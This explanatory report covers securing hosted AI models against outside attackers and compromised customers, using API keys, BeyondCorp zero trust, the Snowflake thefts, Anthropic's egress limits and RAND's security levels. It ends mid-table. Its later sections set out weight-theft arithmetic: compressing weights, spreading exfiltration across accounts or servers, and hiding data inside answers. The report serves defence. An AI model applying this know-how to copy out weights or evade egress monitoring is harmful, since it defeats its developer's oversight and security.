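# Protecting hosted AI models and access to them from outside attackers and compromised customers

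## What a hosted AI model is and what its defender has to trust

A hosted AI model is one that a company runs on servers it controls and offers to customers over the internet. Customers never receive the model itself. Their software sends a prompt, the text the model is to work on, through an application programming interface (API) and gets an answer back. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their most capable models this way. Cloud computing companies adopted a similar arrangement earlier for storage and business software. Hosting a model likewise shifts the work of defence from the user's device to the remote service and the connection to it.

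The servers hold the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run inference, which means using the model to produce answers, without the developer. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense. According to RAND, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture besides the weights. Computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture, which is the layout of the model's calculations, from the weights.

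The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, which makes it easier for the defender to notice someone copying them out. But a model that earns money through an API has to stay online, so its owner cannot protect it by disconnecting it from the internet.

### From the customer's program to the answer

Suppose a law firm's program asks a hosted model to summarise a contract. The program's request includes an API key, a long secret string that the provider issued to the firm's account. OpenAI's *Production best practices* shows the key in a request header after the word "Bearer", which means that the key gives access to whoever presents it.

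The program then opens an encrypted connection, normally with TLS, the protocol that also secures websites. TLS lets the program check that it has reached the provider and not an impostor. It also hides the contents of messages from the networks in between, though someone watching those networks can still see when messages pass and how long they are. The provider identifies the customer mainly by the key.

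*Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes two arrangements for handling prompts. In the simpler one, the provider's service decrypts the prompt on arrival and forwards it to the machine that runs the model. The other keeps the prompt encrypted until it is inside a sealed-off part of that machine, and requires special hardware.

A gateway stands between the customers and the pool of inference servers. *Lodestar* (Lim, Shan et al., 2026) describes a gateway that splits each prompt into tokens and compares its opening passage with passages that each server has recently processed. The gateway then picks a server, forwards the request and updates its index. The comparison saves work because a server that has already processed the same opening can reuse the result. Such a gateway must have the prompt in readable form to make the comparison. Many providers also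 run a filter over the prompt to block harmful requests, and another over the answer.

Each serving unit holds a full copy of the weights in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips. Anthropic splits each of its models, which are too large for one chip, across tens of chips or more, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The server processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer, then adds the remaining tokens one at a time, drawing each from probabilities that the model computes. It caches intermediate results from the prompt to avoid recomputing them. That cache stays in memory after the answer is complete, according to *Simple is Better* (2026), a paper on scheduling such requests. Traces of the contract therefore stay in memory after the request ends, until newer data replaces them.

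Inference needs the weights, the prompt and the answer in unencrypted form, so whoever controls the machine can read all three unless special hardware prevents it. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The answer then goes back to the law firm's program over the encrypted connection.

Several companies may share control of this path. Cohere's *Security Model*, an AI company's description of its own service, names four parties that could read a customer's data in a conventional deployment: the supplier of the machines, whoever runs the serving software, the supplier of the model, and the operator that assembles the service. One company can fill all four roles. In September 2025, Anthropic was serving its Claude models through its own API and through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex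 AI. Some requests also pass through a router or reseller, a company that accepts prompts and forwards them to companies that run models.

| Step | Who controls it | What that party can read |
|---|---|---|
| Program writes the prompt and attaches the key | Customer | Key and prompt |
| Router, reseller or other tool forwards the request (optional) | Outside company | Prompt and answer, often the key |
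| Encrypted connection carries the request | Network operators | Timing and size of messages |
| Gateway checks the key, filters and routes | Provider | Prompt, answer and account details |
| Inference server runs the model | Provider, on its own or a cloud company's machines | Weights, prompt and answer |
| Program receives the text | Customer | Answer |

A customer controls what it sends to a hosted model and what it does with the answer, but sees little of what happens in between. In August 2025 a fault at Anthropic sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer prompts. The fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, but customers could report only that some answers had got worse. The company's engineers were slow to trace it, partly because internal privacy controls limited their access to conversations. Such controls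 protect customers, but customers rely on the provider to set them.

### When the customer holds the weights

The developer may instead publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model, or install the model on the customer's own machines. The customer then controls the whole path, including the filters.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what the developer of an open-weight model gives up. Users can switch off any filter that runs outside the model. Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. This training is harder to remove, but users can undo it by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. People have already produced thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled this way. The developer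 also cannot see how people use their copies of the model or take those copies back.

In April 2025 outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An API also lets the developer check who its customers are, monitor for misuse and enforce its usage rules. Once others hold the weights, the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", according to a joint Microsoft and NVIDIA paper covered in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The organisation that runs the model then has to supply its own safeguards.

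Hosting a model lets its developer intervene after release, but it does not guarantee security. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter supporting open weights that had more than 270 signatories by early August, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released. It correctly argues that closed models can also suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders cannot detect. Some of the advantages of hosting are also weaker than they look. In several studies cited by Casper and colleagues, researchers tampered with hosted models through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. Attackers may also search an open-weight model for flaws that a similar closed model shares, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The value of being able to intervene depends on how well the developer knows who is using the connection.

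### Four things an attacker may want

An attacker may want the weights, a functional copy of the model's abilities, unauthorised use of the model, or other customers' prompts. Keeping the weights on a server protects only the weights directly.

To steal a model's weights, an attacker has to get into the provider's network, or recruit someone already inside, and copy terabytes of data out. RAND studied this kind of theft and defined five security levels, ranked by how capable an attacker each should withstand. Hosting makes theft harder because customers never receive the weights file, and because most people who work with a model don't need to read the weights in full. This protection has a small gap, since researchers have recovered some parameters of hosted models using only the models' answers.

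A rival that wants the model's abilities can send it a great many prompts, collect the answers and train its own model on them, without stealing the weights. This is called distillation. The server provides the answers as part of its normal service. Using distillation does not itself prove wrongdoing. The signatories of the open letter call it a widely used way to improve and evaluate models, and distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". The difference lies largely in permission and purpose, which a defender cannot determine from a single request.

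Other attackers only want the model's answers. With someone else's key, they can run the model at that person's expense or do things that would have got their own account closed. OpenAI warns customers that a leaked key can lead to unauthorised charges and activity that breaks its terms. RAND's study excludes the misuse of legitimate APIs, which makes sense because defences against stealing weights don't stop requests made with a valid key.

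Hosting increases the risk to prompts. A law firm that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to show its contracts to a provider. A hosted service gathers the contracts, medical notes and source code of many organisations in one place, in readable form. A provider that controls its own servers can read everything in plain text, according to *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential inference, and if the provider rents a virtual machine, the cloud company can examine that machine's memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping weights secret and keeping user data secret as independent aims that need separate designs. A provider can keep its weights fully secret while its customers still have to trust it with their data.

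### What the provider assumes about its customers

Prompts from someone distilling the model or using a stolen key look like ordinary requests. A provider that treats ordinary-looking requests as legitimate assumes four things: that only the customer it issued the key to holds it, that the customer is who they claim to be, that no intruder has got into the customer's systems, and that any intermediary passes requests on honestly.

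Keys leak easily, and anyone who has a key can use it. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* compares a key to a credit card number and lists accidental exposure among the most common causes of leaks. Developers leave keys in code they publish on GitHub, a site for sharing software, or enter them into other companies' tools. OpenAI also warns against building a key into a mobile app, which developers may do to avoid running a server.

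Even if a key never leaks, the provider can't tell from it who the holder is. Casper and colleagues list "know your customer" checks, familiar from banking, among the strategies that an API makes possible. But many account holders build products for their own users, whom the provider never deals with directly. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* gives a sample request with a "safety identifier", a label such as "user_123456" that the customer's software supplies for the person behind the request. The provider has to trust the customer to label people accurately. A dishonest customer could split one person's requests across many labels or use the same label for many people.

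An intruder on the customer's machine can read the prompt before encryption and the answer after decryption. The intruder can also copy the key, or leave it in place and send requests from the customer's own program. Better protection on the provider's side does not secure the customer's machine. Cohere offers a service designed to stop even its own staff from reading prompts, but it lists "Your own client environment" among the things the customer must still trust.

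A router or reseller typically receives the customer's request in readable form and opens its own connection to the provider. The customer cannot reliably tell from the response alone whether the intermediary kept a copy, altered the prompt or used a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. Some tools use the customer's own key instead of the tool developer's, and Anthropic tells customers that sharing a key gives the developer access to their account.

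### Shared responsibility

The cloud industry has a standard way of dividing these duties. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. Amazon looks after the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits physical machines into virtual ones. The customer's duties depend on the service. A customer who rents a virtual machine must patch its operating system and configure its firewall, while a customer who rents only storage leaves the operating system to Amazon and manages its own data and access permissions. According to Microsoft, customers of every cloud service remain responsible for their data, their endpoints (the devices on their side of the connection), their accounts and their access management.

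Microsoft divides the work of securing AI services into three layers. The platform layer covers the weights, the machines that run them and the filters on prompts and answers. The two layers above it are the application that calls the model and the way people use that application. A company that buys access through an API and writes its own program leaves the platform to the provider and takes on much of the rest. In its advice on keys and passwords, OpenAI also calls security "a shared responsibility," the cloud industry's phrase.

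All four assumptions concern things that the customer or an intermediary controls, where the provider has little power to act. This matters less for services such as file storage, where a customer that loses its password mainly exposes its own files. A customer that loses its key to a hosted model may face a large bill, but the thief can also use the model and, with enough requests, collect the material for a copy. Those losses fall on the provider even though it was not careless.

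Providers have taken on a small part of protecting customers' keys. OpenAI lets a customer's administrators cap the lifetime of new keys and strongly recommends expiry dates, but leaves the choice to the customer. It also disables a key immediately when it detects one on the public internet or inside an app in an app store. GitHub scans public code for Anthropic's keys and notifies Anthropic, which deactivates them automatically. These searches find only keys that have been exposed publicly. If a thief takes a key from a private machine and doesn't publish it, the provider can detect the theft only from how the key is used.

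## What cloud computing learned: Google's BeyondCorp and the Snowflake thefts

Employers had to deal with stolen passwords and infected laptops long before AI companies did. Most relied on a perimeter, a firewall that separated the office network from the internet, and anyone inside it could reach many internal systems. Employees working from home joined the office network through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel that gave their computers the same access as those in the office.

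*BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014), the first in a series of papers by Google staff, gave two reasons to stop relying on a firewall around the company network. An attacker who gets past the firewall can reach the systems behind it fairly easily. Companies were also moving work onto phones and cloud services, which made the perimeter hard to enforce. According to Duo's *Moving Beyond the Perimeter*, Google said the change was prompted partly by Operation Aurora, a 2009 intrusion into its network. Google's new system, also called BeyondCorp, gave users no extra access for being on the office network. Google moved its internal applications onto the internet, and employees used them the same way from the office or a café.

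The general approach is called zero trust, a name coined by John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-207, sets out its principles. A zero trust system decides separately whether to allow each access request, grants no more access than the task needs, and treats the network as though an attacker were already on it. Rose and colleagues compare the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers who have passed the security checkpoint mingle with staff and crew in the boarding area and everyone there is trusted. Zero trust shrinks the trusted area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to whatever it protects.

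### How BeyondCorp handles a request

When a Google employee opens an internal finance application from a café, the request goes first to the access proxy, a server in front of Google's internal web applications. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains how the proxy identifies both the laptop and the person using it. The employee logs in, and the laptop proves cryptographically that it has the private key matching its certificate, a digital identity document. If the key is stored in a security chip, a thief can't copy it to another computer.

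The proxy then queries a central service, the access control engine, which allows or denies the request. Some of the engine's rules cover the whole company, such as one that stops low-trust machines from submitting source code, while others apply to a single application. If the engine allows the request, the proxy removes the employee's login credential and forwards the rest to the finance application over a separate encrypted connection. The application never receives the credential, so it can't reuse it to make other requests through the proxy.

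The answer depends heavily on what Google knows about the laptop. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp*, describe an inventory of devices that drew on more than 15 sources of data, including vulnerability scanners, and took in about three million updates a day. Another program uses the inventory to place each machine in a trust tier, and reassesses it when its condition changes or it stops reporting. Each application has a minimum tier. Osborn and colleagues give examples of how a machine's condition affects what it can reach:

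| Condition of the machine | Access |
|---|---|
| Encrypted, with the latest security patches, working management software and consistent records | May qualify for a high trust tier |
| Missing some non-critical patches | Some business applications but not others |
| Missing a critical patch, or antivirus software reports an infection | Possibly only the services that repair it |
| Known to be lost or stolen | None |

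A machine needs more than a certificate to get in. If someone copies a certificate to a second computer, that computer's other identifiers won't match the inventory, and the system lowers that computer's trust tier. Google relies on the inventory so heavily that it doesn't publish a list of revoked certificates, the usual remedy when one leaks. According to Cittadini and colleagues, Google would keep control even if it lost the master key that signs its certificates, because the system doesn't trust a new certificate until the machine appears in the inventory.

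Google could also make employees fix their machines. When an exploitable flaw was found in plug-ins supplied with its Chrome browser, staff wrote a rule that sent anyone using an out-of-date version to update instructions. Google enforced the rule across the company within 30 minutes.

### Why the laptop still matters

BeyondCorp moved the access decision from the office network to the channel between the employee and the application, but Google still checked the endpoint because the channel's security depends on the endpoint's condition. Encryption doesn't stop an intruder who controls the laptop, because the intruder is already at one end of the channel and can send requests through the employee's open session. The proxy still receives a genuine certificate and login.

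King, Janosko and colleagues at Google (2018) wrote in *BeyondCorp* that "the platforms that make up the fleet are the new perimeter", meaning employees' computers and the software on them. They observed that advanced attackers try to reuse the trust a company has already placed in a device, its stored credentials or its user.

Google could check its employees' computers because it managed them. It added each machine to the inventory on delivery, before anyone used it. Employees had to report a lost laptop before they could get a replacement. When a machine failed the trust criteria, Google reduced its access and sent the owner instructions for repairing it. *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world* (Saltonstall, 2018) told other companies to begin with an authoritative list of every computer their employees used.

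These checks were useful but imperfect. Osborn and colleagues found that typing errors and parts swapped during repairs corrupted device records, and that some machines lost access they should have had. An undetected infection may leave a machine's trust tier unchanged. King and colleagues therefore advised companies to assume that attackers would compromise some machines, and to keep records for later investigations.

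A company that sells access to a model through an API has no such inventory of its customers' machines. It didn't buy the law firm's server, can't install software on it, and doesn't know whether anyone has patched it this year.

Rose and colleagues recognise this limit. Their principles cover work inside an organisation or with its partners, and they say an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on customers. They make a partial exception for registered customers. A company can set rules for those customers' passwords, offer or require a second proof of identity at login, and watch for unusual requests. These measures concern the account or the request, so the company can't use them to determine whether the customer's computer is safe.

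### How thieves got into Snowflake accounts

Snowflake is a cloud service that companies use to store and analyse large datasets. In 2024 thieves copied data from many of its customers' accounts and demanded money for it. Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, investigated the thefts and published a report that June, naming the group UNC5537.

The passwords came from infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved passwords and other credentials from an infected computer. Criminals trade the stolen credentials in bulk. The group probably assembled its list of Snowflake logins from several such collections, according to iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments*. *UNC5537*, an entry in the malware catalogue Malpedia, links six infostealers to the campaign, including RedLine and Vidar.

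Some of the infected machines belonged to contractors for Snowflake's customers. Some of these machines were also used for games and pirated software, according to Cybersecurity Help's *UNC5537 hackers target Snowflake customers for data theft and extortion* (2024). A contractor with several clients may keep passwords for all of them on one laptop, and that laptop may not be in any client's inventory.

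Many of the passwords were old. The earliest infection that Mandiant tied to a password used in the thefts dated from November 2020, according to CyberMaterial's *UNC5537 Attacks Snowflake Customers* (2024), and the password still worked more than three years later. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that about 80% of the accounts the group used had credentials already known to have leaked.

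From 14 April 2024 the group logged in through Snowflake's ordinary web page and command-line tool. The affected accounts did not use multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. They also lacked allow-lists, which restrict logins to approved network addresses, so a username and password were enough to log in from anywhere. The group offered the stolen data for sale on crime forums and extorted its owners, making more than $2 million, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach*.

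Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that 165 organisations were told they had potentially been exposed. News reports often give this as the number that the thieves hit. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant said that the group had got into more than 100 customers' accounts, according to Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree*, which names Santander and Ticketmaster among the victims. Snowflake had more than 9,820 customers, so even 165 is under 2% of them.

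Mandiant traced every incident it handled in the Snowflake campaign to stolen customer credentials and found no evidence that a breach of Snowflake's own systems was responsible. Mandiant was helping Snowflake respond to the thefts, so it was not disinterested. But the old infostealer records are evidence that criminals had many of the passwords before the campaign began.

BeyondCorp would probably have stopped a thief who had only a password. The proxy would have refused the thief's own computer because it had no certificate and was not in the inventory. Snowflake had no similar knowledge of its customers' machines, but it could have required MFA. It left that decision to customers, in line with the cloud industry's shared responsibility model. Many customers made the mistake of not requiring MFA, and only Snowflake could have set a minimum standard for all of them.

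In June 2024, according to CyberMaterial, Snowflake said it was developing a plan to require controls such as MFA and network address restrictions. These would have made a stolen password much less useful on the thief's own computer, though they would not have cleaned an infected laptop or stopped an infostealer from copying the password.

### Attacks that get around the login

MFA protects the login step. Once a user has logged in, the service gives the browser a session token, a string that shows the user has already logged in, so they don't have to do it again on every page. Browsers usually store the token in a cookie. A thief who copies the token can often continue the session elsewhere without an MFA prompt.

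Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) describes groups that tricked people into giving up credentials and session cookies, then used them to get past MFA and into cloud systems. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026), which introduces Mandiant's annual report, says attackers also took long-lived OAuth tokens, which let one application act on a user's behalf in another, often long after the user approved it. Attackers also broke into software vendors, took keys that the vendors had written into their code, and used them to enter customers' systems.

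Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) recommends forms of MFA that resist interception, such as hardware security keys. These defeat fake login pages that pass a user's code on to the real service. They help less if malware on the user's computer copies the session token after a genuine login.

Stolen credentials were the second most common way into the systems that Mandiant investigated for its 2025 report, at 16% of cases. A year later, phone calls that deceive employees were second, at 11%, and were the most common way into cloud systems, at 23%. These figures come from cases that Mandiant's clients asked it to investigate, so they may not represent attacks in general. Credentials may matter just as much as before, since a caller may be trying to obtain a password or persuade someone to approve a login.

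Companies that manage their own laptops can still be exposed through other machines. Mandiant warns about work passwords on personal computers and in synchronised browsers. An employee who uses the same browser account at home and at work may unknowingly sync a work password to the home computer, and an infostealer there can collect it. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes North Korean attackers who exploited a connection between someone's personal and corporate devices, then moved from a compromised endpoint into the company's cloud systems.

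### What carries over to model APIs

People sign in to a model provider's website to create keys, set spending limits and read bills, while customers' programs use a key to send prompts. The lesson from Snowflake applies directly to the website logins. The provider can require MFA for them instead of recommending it, and can make sessions expire sooner.

It can't ask the same of the programs, because nobody is there to enter a code from a phone when the law firm's software summarises contracts at three in the morning. Rose and colleagues note that software agents may face weaker authentication requirements than human users, such as an API key instead of MFA. MFA on the website can stop a thief with a stolen password from creating a new key, but not from using an existing one. A stolen key is like a stolen session token, but it may last much longer.

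Google's access proxy could skip the user check for automated requests, such as management software fetching security updates, because nobody was present to log in. Google could still identify the machine by its certificate and look up its condition in the inventory. A model provider that accepts a bearer key without a login can do neither. Binding the key to a device would let the provider identify the machine, but a thief who had infected that device could still use the key from it.

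Expiry dates limit how long a stolen key to an AI model is useful, as they do for passwords. A password stolen in 2020 would have been useless in 2024 if the Snowflake customer had changed it in the meantime. Osborn and colleagues describe a stricter version at Google, which gave shorter-lived credentials to machines with access to more sensitive data. A program can collect a new key automatically, but it needs another credential to do so. An intruder who stays on the customer's server may be able to steal that credential or collect each new key.

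An allow-list can restrict the law firm's key to its own server's address, which would stop a thief from using the key elsewhere. But a developer who works from a laptop in different places would keep getting blocked. Allow-lists also bring back the trust in network location that BeyondCorp set out to remove. Rose and colleagues permit location as one piece of evidence among several, and it is reasonable evidence for a provider that can't inspect the customer's machine. However, an allow-list wouldn't stop an intruder on the law firm's server, because the requests would come from the approved address.

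Providers can also look for unusual use. Rose and colleagues give the example of a customer website that suddenly receives many requests from unfamiliar or outdated browsers, which may indicate an automated attack. This sign is of little use for a model API, where requests are automated anyway. A sudden rise in volume is more informative, but it may only mean that the customer has launched a new product.

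The customer is better placed to check the endpoints. Rose and colleagues describe companies that put their own access controls in front of services hosted in other companies' clouds. The law firm could do this with a model by keeping the API key on a single gateway, requiring staff to send their prompts through it, and having the gateway check each laptop against the firm's inventory. Someone who stole a laptop would then find no API key on it. The provider could encourage this, but it could not tell from a prompt and a valid key whether the customer had set up a gateway or whether the gateway was secure.

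## Keeping weights in the data centre: Anthropic's limits on outbound traffic

A provider can't inspect its customers' computers, but it runs the servers that hold its models' weights, so it can decide which employees log in to them, which programs run on them and how much data leaves them. Limiting outbound data, or egress, protects weights better than most other secrets, because terabytes of weights take far longer to send than a password.

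Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights, so that the weights' size makes them slower to steal. How much this helps depends on who the thief is, how far they can compress the weights, and how much outbound traffic the provider must allow to serve its customers.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft offers a way to judge such measures. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of leading AI companies, and listed 38 methods that could help someone steal weights. These range from guessing passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribing employees and seizing the building by force. Attackers have used the great majority of them in real operations.

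RAND then divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources. The experts scored how likely each class was to succeed with each method against a technology company with only basic security. Probably only the two strongest classes, mainly state-backed groups, could succeed with eight of the methods. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers of that class, and it also needs all the protections of the levels below.

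| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, logs and multi-factor authentication for staff |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying hard, and a cap on requests per credential |
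| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Output limits built into hardware, and four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation except for production use, and eight independent layers |

SL5 is hard to reconcile with running a public service. It calls for keeping weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies in production use, which serve requests from the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND recommended developing special hardware that would hold the weights and expose only a narrow interface.

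SL3 already limits customers of a public server to sending text and receiving the model's tokens or the scores behind them. Employees often need more freedom, so RAND suggests letting them run their own code on the weights, on a server whose total output stays below about 1% of the weights' size per year. It gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. Employees who need unrestricted access would work in a secured room, on computers with no network connection.

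RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly allowance of one gigabyte of output, for perhaps 50 accounts. Taking out one terabyte would then require more than 80 years with one account, or 20 months with all 50. RAND warns that a thief may not need the full file, because a model can work well with its weights stored at lower precision, and part of a model may be useful alone. It advises companies to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the full size. For a one-terabyte model, an intruder with all 50 accounts could take that much in two months, so the allowance works only if the company also stops one intruder from taking over many accounts.

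### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with its Claude Opus 4 model. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a tier in Anthropic's own policy, which requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic was concerned that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need ASL-3, but applied it as a precaution.

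The security part of ASL-3 added more than 100 controls. Under one of them, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An intruder who takes over one employee's account still has to persuade someone else to approve access.

Anthropic also put allow-lists on its employees' computers, so that only approved programs can run. The lists would probably block an ordinary infostealer like those behind the Snowflake thefts, but only on machines that Anthropic manages. The company claims only that the lists and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware".

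Anthropic said both measures followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations, but called the egress limits more experimental. The limits restrict the flow of data out of the secure environments where the weights are kept. Unusually heavy traffic can also alert the security team, which can then block it. Setting the limits had the side benefit of making Anthropic's engineers find out what data was leaving and why. The company called the limits "preliminary" and did not publish the permitted rate. It expected eventually to set the rate so low that a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems would still struggle to copy the weights out before someone noticed. It also said it might one day have to move weights onto networks with no outside connection.

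ASL-3 covers theft by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and state-sponsored hackers who aren't specifically targeting Anthropic. It leaves out states that do target the company, along with about ten other groups with comparable resources. It also leaves out "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. The two-person rule partly restrains them, but Anthropic did not claim to be protected against them. RAND's SL3 makes no such exception for insiders, so a company could meet the ASL-3 standard without reaching SL3.

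Anthropic excluded hostile states because it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. That may be true of weapons, but this reasoning doesn't cover a state that wants the weights so that its own companies can skip the cost of training a similar model.

Egress limits also have to cover every copy of the weights, because a strict limit at one site does little good if a thief can copy the weights from another. Anthropic requires partners that host its models, such as Amazon and Google, to have equivalent security controls. Its summary of those controls includes multi-factor authentication, audit logs, code review by several people and approval before anyone gets access, but doesn't mention egress limits.

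Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed the basis of these commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if competitors match them. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the ASL-3 protections still apply across Anthropic's models and that its security must now cover insider threats. The post also says that Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's SL4. This recommendation is weaker than a promise by Anthropic to reach SL4 itself. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July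 2026.

### How long a theft takes

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

t = W / (c × r)

Here W is the size of the weights, c is the factor by which the thief compresses them, and r is the rate at which data can leave, which the defender controls. The table applies the formula to a one-terabyte model, first uncompressed and then compressed by a factor of 16.

| Permitted rate | Uncompressed | Compressed 16 times |
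|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 7 days |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for researchers) | 285 years | 18 years |

These figures are illustrative and don't describe any company's actual servers. They are upper bounds on the thief's speed, because they assume that stolen data continuously uses the whole permitted rate. In practice, the thief has to share the connection with legitimate traffic and avoid attracting attention.

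An egress limit gives the security team time to identify a thief, but this only helps if someone is monitoring the traffic. If the limit is 100 kilobytes a second, a company that checks its traffic every month would probably notice the theft of uncompressed weights before it finished, but could easily miss the theft of compressed weights.

A provider can't make r as low as it likes, because customers' answers have to leave through the same connection. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens a second and each token takes up 4 bytes. The server ordinarily sends out 40 kilobytes a second, and a limit below that would delay answers. If a thief replaced every answer with pieces of the weights, stealing one terabyte would take 289 days. But a large service has many servers, and if 1,000 of them each sent a different piece, the same theft would take about 7 hours.

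The 7-hour figure again assumes the fastest possible theft, in which customers would receive gibberish and complain within minutes. A thief who wants to remain unnoticed has to hide the data inside answers that still look normal, which leaves much less room for it. Even so, the example shows that the provider of a popular service has to monitor the total traffic across all servers as well as limit each one.

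Limits on each customer have a similar weakness. RAND's SL3 caps the number of requests made with one credential, but a thief can open many accounts and collect a little data through each. RAND therefore asks providers to look for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account.

Some of RAND's experts considered output limits an extremely useful defence that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A limit of 400 kilobytes an hour may suit a small group of researchers, but the 1,000 servers in the example send out 360,000 times as much just by answering customers.

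### How far a thief can compress the weights

The compression factor c is the part of the formula that the thief controls. Companies routinely compress models to make them cheaper to run, typically by storing each weight with fewer bits. They can only go so far, because the compressed model still has to work quickly and well. A thief can compress the weights further, because the stolen file can be useless on arrival as long as some extra training can repair it later.

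In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They compressed two small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B (about 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights), retrained the compressed versions, and measured how much of the models' abilities remained. The scores below are from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%. The size reductions assume that the original stores each weight in 16 bits.

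| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11 times | 48.5 |

The 1.15-bit result was about 14-fold compression. The compressed model's exam score barely fell, but it was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text. Brown and colleagues generously describe this as 16-fold compression without loss of performance. Repairing the model took only one billion tokens of training text, about 0.01% of what its developer had used to train it. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the model's knowledge had survived in the compressed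 file.

The larger model did worse, losing 9 points at a 7-fold reduction and 22 points at an 11-fold one. But it received only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller model received. A thief could use much more, so the result leaves open how well a large model can perform after such reductions.

The study's most alarming figure is a possible 160-fold reduction in size for Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. That figure is based on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test whether the model still gave good answers. Within one family of models, the match was closer for larger models, which is some reason to think that frontier models would compress well. The 160-fold figure is too uncertain to plan on, but RAND's advice to assume a tenfold reduction now looks like a minimum.

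Brown and colleagues also estimated what compression would do for a thief who had already broken into a service resembling OpenAI's. They assumed a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, and a thief with 200,000 accounts who could use a tenth of each account's output to carry hidden data. They also assumed 32-fold compression, slightly beyond anything they had tested on a model's answers. The thief's chance of finishing undetected is (1 − p)^t, where p is the chance of detection on any one day and t is the number of days. They set p at 0.1%. These assumptions lead to the following results:

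| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
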